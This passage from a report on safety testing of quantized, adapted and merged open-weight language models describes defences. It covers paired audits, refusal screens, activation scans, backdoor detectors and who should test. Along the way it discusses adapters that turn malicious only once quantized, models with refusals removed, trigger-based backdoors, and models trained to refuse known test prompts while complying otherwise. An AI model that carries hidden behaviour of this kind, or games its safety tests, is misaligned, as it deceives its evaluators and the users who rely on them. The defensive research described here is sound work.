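A tester who has the parent model can compare the derivative with it instead of evaluating the derivative from scratch. Li and colleagues propose this for companies that load a third-party adapter on a quantized base, the setup their hijacked adapters exploit. The company prepares test inputs with known acceptable answers and sorts them into groups, such as requests that a moderation adapter should allow and requests it should block. It then runs the adapter on the full-precision base and on the exact quantized base it plans to use, keeping the prompts the same and removing randomness from the answers.

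The company counts the decisions that were acceptable at full precision and became unacceptable after quantization. For each group $c$ it calculates

$$H_c = \frac{\text{inputs in } c \text{ that went from acceptable to unacceptable}}{\text{all inputs in } c}$$

and turns the combination down if $H_c$ is above a set tolerance in any group. Suppose the adapter should block 60 requests. It blocks 55 at full precision and 50 at 4 bits, a net loss of 5, or about 8%. But the 4-bit version may have let through 9 requests that the other blocked, and blocked 4 that the other let through. In that case $H_c$ is 9/60, or 15%, and the company would reject the adapter under the 12.5% tolerance that Li and colleagues used for moderation.

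Tests of the audit covered three tasks and five 4-bit methods, with 100 batches of test inputs for each of the 15 pairings of task and method. The audit caught the hijacked adapter in every batch for 14 pairings and in 99% of batches for the other. It wrongly rejected the honest adapter in 4% of batches for one pairing, 1% for another and none for the rest. Each group had 60 inputs, and a full comparison required between 240 and 1,080 short answers.

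Li and colleagues set the tolerance at 50% for the financial and function-calling tasks, so an adapter could change almost half the decisions in a group and still pass. The attack far exceeded that tolerance with the five methods they audited. But with settings the attacker hadn't prepared for, the success rate of the function-calling attack sometimes fell well below 50%, so the adapter would probably have passed. A lower tolerance would catch more attacks but also reject more honest adapters, since some 4-bit methods damage the honest financial adapter too.

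The audit also depends on which groups the company thinks to include. The function-calling test covered the eight most frequent functions, so it would have missed an attack on a rare one. Because the audit counts only new errors, the company also needs an ordinary test at full precision to catch adapters that misbehave in both states.

When an adapter fails, the company can try to repair it. Li and colleagues trained the hijacked adapters further on the quantized base, using up to 256 trusted examples for each task. The attack's average success rate fell from 75% to 6% for moderation, from 99% to 1% for financial news and from 94% to zero for function calling. But the repaired adapter is a new derivative, so the company has to test it again, and it has to redo the repair for each configuration.

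The same method could work for refusals. Someone who quantizes a chat model could send the same harmful requests to the original and the quantized version and count the refusals that turned into answers. This check would have exposed most of the dangerous versions in Kadadekar's study, although refusals are harder to score than moderation labels.

### Screening first and testing what looks suspicious

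Kadadekar proposes a cheaper first step based on how a model words its refusals. A chat model tends to refuse in a few stock phrases. In the versions that lost the most refusals, the remaining refusals tended to begin in more varied ways and to run longer. The refusal-template index combines four measures of this drift: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals spread across openings, and their average length. It has the form

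$$\text{index} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in measure $i$ since the baseline, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is larger for measures that tracked the loss of refusals more closely. A version that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk, and the tester runs the full safety tests on the others.

Excluding baselines, Kadadekar had 45 compressed versions. The index put 23 in the low-risk group and flagged the other 22, including every AWQ and GPTQ version and all ten dangerous ones (the nine hidden dangers described earlier and the 2-bit Mistral that narrowly missed the definition). Testing only the flagged versions would have cut the work by about half without missing any of the ten.

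However, Kadadekar chose the measures, weights and cutoffs using the same 45 versions. Leaving out each version in turn and recalculating the weights from the other 44 gave the same result, but this didn't test the choice of measures or cutoffs on new data. Ten out of ten is also a small sample, and Kadadekar estimates that the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the index for other models and software, and warns that a low score doesn't certify a version as safe.

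The index may not be much better than simpler screens. The share of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten and left the same number in the low-risk group as the index did. The plain change in refusal rate caught eight and left 22 as low risk. A tester still has to run harmful requests, because the index is calculated from the model's refusals. It mainly saves the effort of judging the answers and running the other safety tests.

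In the 144-model example, a screen like this might halve the work of re-testing the base model's eight formats. Nobody has calibrated it for adapters or merges, which can change a model's wording for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a model fine-tuned to write in a particular style would presumably refuse in that style too.

### Looking for altered safety training inside a model

Messenger's scanner examines a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, instead of its answers. The scanner uses pairs of prompts that resemble each other but differ in harmfulness, such as a request for help building an explosive device at home and one for help building a birdhouse. In a model with safety training, the activations for the harmful prompts usually form a separate cluster. The scanner finds the direction between the centres of the two clusters and measures how far apart they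 are:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

The two $\mu$ values are the clusters' average positions along that direction, and $\sigma$ is their typical spread. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5 and counts as critical if it is below 2. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, so scanning all 144 versions would take 24 to 96 minutes.

Messenger tested 14 models and measured how often each complied with 20 harmful requests, using a simple search for refusal phrases. The table shows six of the models.

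| Model | Separation | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, official chat version | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 3.33 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, official chat version | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusals removed | 4.54 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | 97% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, official chat version | 1.39 | 95% |

The scan detected the altered Llama. It also found little of the expected structure in the official Mistral model, and the model's behaviour confirmed this. But the altered Gemma and DarkIdol both passed. When Messenger set the thresholds using 13 models and classified the remaining one, the result matched the model's label in 10 of 14 cases (71%). Two of the four mismatches, including Mistral's, were arguably errors in the labels. The measurements are also imprecise. Repeating the calculation with resampled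 prompt pairs produced wide ranges, 62% of which crossed the passing threshold.

Another check compares the direction between the clusters with the one in a trusted copy of the original model. Messenger counts the altered Gemma as caught because the direction had shifted in many layers. But a scan of only the layer that normally works best for Gemma would have passed the model, because the similarity there was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%. The stated limits are a similarity of at least 0.8 and a fall of less than 20%. DarkIdol escaped both checks, and Messenger concludes that such scans need to accompany tests of behaviour.

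The scan may not save much time. Sending a model 20 harmful requests takes two to three minutes, and that test exposed both of the models that passed the scan. The scan is more useful when a publisher might have trained a model to refuse well-known test prompts while answering others.

This method is also not a promising way to detect damage from compression. Messenger found that the separation in the official Llama fell only from 5.67 to 5.42 at 4 bits. That stability helps identify an uncensored model after quantization. But in Kadadekar's study, the direction associated with refusal stayed more than 97% similar in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those whose refusals had collapsed.

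### Backdoor detectors on compressed models

Some tools look for signs of a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five of these tools on two small image classifiers, one for everyday objects and one for German traffic signs. They had trained both classifiers to give a fixed answer whenever a white square appeared in the corner of a picture.

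| Version | Detectors that found the backdoor, objects | Detectors that found the backdoor, signs | Backdoor success, objects | Backdoor success, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 8 bits | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 4 bits | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 91.0% | 99.3% |

Compression broke only one of the five detectors, Neural Cleanse, although the paper's subtitle claims that compression "breaks backdoor defenses". The other four had already failed at full precision. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest alteration that makes the classifier give that answer for any picture. A backdoored answer needs an unusually small alteration. For the object classifier at full precision, the size was 215.6 for the backdoored answer and 282.1 for the median answer. At 8 bits the search gave 27.9 for every answer, so the backdoored one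 no longer stood out. Pandey and Ye think the rounded weights leave the search without a smooth slope to follow.

They tested one simple attack on one small type of classifier, without tuning the detectors, so the result may not carry over to language models. Their advice is still sensible. Testers should run detectors before quantization, when they work best, and also check the exact version people will use.

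Neither step alone is enough for models that turn harmful only when quantized. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* proposes correcting the weights instead of looking for a backdoor. The user quantizes the model once, measures how far each weight moved, shifts each original weight part of that distance the other way, and quantizes again. The example weight of 0.62 rounds down by 0.12 to 0.50. Shifting it up by half that distance gives 0.68, which rounds to 0.75 instead of 0.50.

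The paper reports that this correction reduced the success of hidden backdoors in image classifiers to almost zero and suppressed three kinds of hidden behaviour in language models with little loss of ability. The correction doesn't protect against ordinary backdoors or tampered conversion software. Its procedure chooses the size of the shift partly by measuring how well the attack still works, which a user who knows nothing about the attack can't do. Because the correction changes many weights, the corrected model needs its own safety evaluation.

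### Testing likely derivatives before release

Developers can do part of this work before anyone else has the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that developers must consider a distribution of possible downstream versions instead of one deployed system. It says that testing the worst that malicious fine-tuning could achieve is necessary before release, and it lists pruning, quantization and merging among the other changes to cover.

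OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the best-known example of testing modified versions of a model. OpenAI argued that its tests should cover a "reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". It fine-tuned internal versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and chemistry, and in cyberattacks. Its safety advisory group concluded that even these versions stayed below the level OpenAI calls High in both areas. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests.

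As with the uncensored models discussed earlier, a capability result of this kind can apply to many derivatives, so the developer doesn't need to list every file that others might make. But it applies only if the developer's attack was at least as strong as a real attacker's, and someone might later find a better training method or merge the model with one that specializes in the dangerous subject.

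Refusals have no equivalent shortcut. Casper and colleagues report that, in third-party tests, the best methods for making safeguards resist fine-tuning withstand only several hundred training steps. An attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer should therefore assume that someone will remove the refusals, and test separately whether ordinary changes weaken them by accident.

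To catch these accidental losses, a developer could test a small selection of likely versions. In the example, the developer might test the base model in all eight formats, and each of the five adapters and two merged models in the most popular compressed format. That makes 15 evaluations instead of 144. The selection would miss problems that arise only in a particular combination, such as an adapter that works with one 4-bit method and fails with another. The developer also can't test adapters that nobody has made yet, so most of this work has to wait until after release.

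OpenAI's fine-tuning tests also show how hard it is to evaluate the exact file that people receive. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that they used a near-final checkpoint with capabilities similar to the finished model's. Read strictly, the timing criterion would put whatever OpenAI changed after that checkpoint in the packaging stage. The similar capabilities matter more than the difference in checkpoints for a worst-case capability test, but they would be weaker evidence of exactly how often the released model refuses.

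### Attaching results to a file

A test result is more useful if users can tell which file it describes, so the tester can publish it with the file's checksum, or hash. The tester should state the precision too, because the checksum will still match if a user rounds the weights while loading the file. A complete record would also name the adapter, the template and the software.

Messenger points out that exact matching by checksum fails even for legitimate changes such as quantization and format conversion. Separate conversions of one model often give different files, so someone who wants a tested model does better to download a file that somebody has already tested than to convert the model themselves.

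A signature proves who signed a file, but not that anyone tested the model or converted it honestly. A criminal can sign a malicious model, and a volunteer will unknowingly sign a backdoored one if an attacker has compromised their conversion software. The signature also stays valid if the user later loads an adapter on top of the model. Signing the test record as well shows who vouches for the result, but not how thorough the test was.

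When a model file arrives without records, a tester may still be able to work out which model it came from. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct model family trees from weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These can help the tester find the right parent model to compare it with.

### Who should do the testing

Four parties could test a derivative, and each lacks something that another has.

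| Party | What it can do best | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Test dangerous capabilities and publish the prompts and results for others to compare | Knowledge of changes that other people make later |
| Converter | Compare the parent with the converted file once, on behalf of everyone who downloads it | Often money and expertise |
| Hub | See which files are popular and display the test results | Capacity to test every upload, and any view of changes made on users' computers |
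| Company or person running the model | Test the exact combination in use | Often expertise, and sometimes the full-precision parent |

Only the company or person running the model knows the final configuration, so they have to do some of the checking. A bank that uses a quantized model with its own adapter can reasonably run a paired audit before serving customers. For a popular file, the converter is better placed to run the refusal test, since it would be wasteful for thousands of hobbyists to repeat it and few of them would do so. Kadadekar's advice fits this stage, since converters often check quality already and could run safety tests at the same time.

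Hubs have the most files to test. Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break its rules, and that testing models under attack is especially expensive at that scale. Messenger cites a count of 8,608 collections of files on the site whose makers had altered the models' safety training. A hub could still run a short refusal test on its most downloaded files and test others when users report problems.

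Current law places almost no duty on volunteers who convert models, and there are good reasons not to add a broad one. Open models are valuable partly because many people can study and adapt them without central control. Volunteers can't hire the specialists needed to test for dangerous biology. Some would stop publishing if they faced legal risk, and their users would convert models at home, producing many untested files instead of one that somebody could have tested. A duty would also do little to stop attackers, who could ignore it or fake test results.

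Small developers who train their own models have a similar case. OpenAI's worst-case tests relied on one of the strongest training systems in the industry, which a university group releasing a 1-billion-weight model can't match. Such a model is also unlikely to come near the thresholds those tests look for. A fixed duty would therefore take the largest share of these developers' resources while revealing the least about serious danger.

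These objections are weaker against a short refusal test, which takes little computing, and against the narrower duty on large distributors suggested earlier. If that duty started at a certain number of downloads, it would exempt most volunteers but surprise some, such as the one whose quantized copies of a Darwin model had about 22,000 downloads. The hub could run the refusal test itself on popular files from people without the means to test them, which would take about an hour of computing per file at Messenger's speed. It could label the remaining files "not tested since conversion".
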